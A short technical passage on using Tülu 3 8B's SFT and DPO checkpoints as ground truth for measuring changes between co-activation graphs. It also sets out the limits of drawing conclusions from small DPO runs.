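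Tülu 3 8B's SFT and DPO checkpoints can serve as ground truth for the distance between their co-activation graphs, if the tester builds both graphs on one type of GPU. They can also show whether each edge that a tool lists really changed, but not which changes DPO usually makes. Finding that out would take more DPO runs from the same SFT checkpoint, because Chen and colleagues' small DPO runs, which barely stood out from rerun noise, are a poor guide to Ai2's far larger DPO stage.
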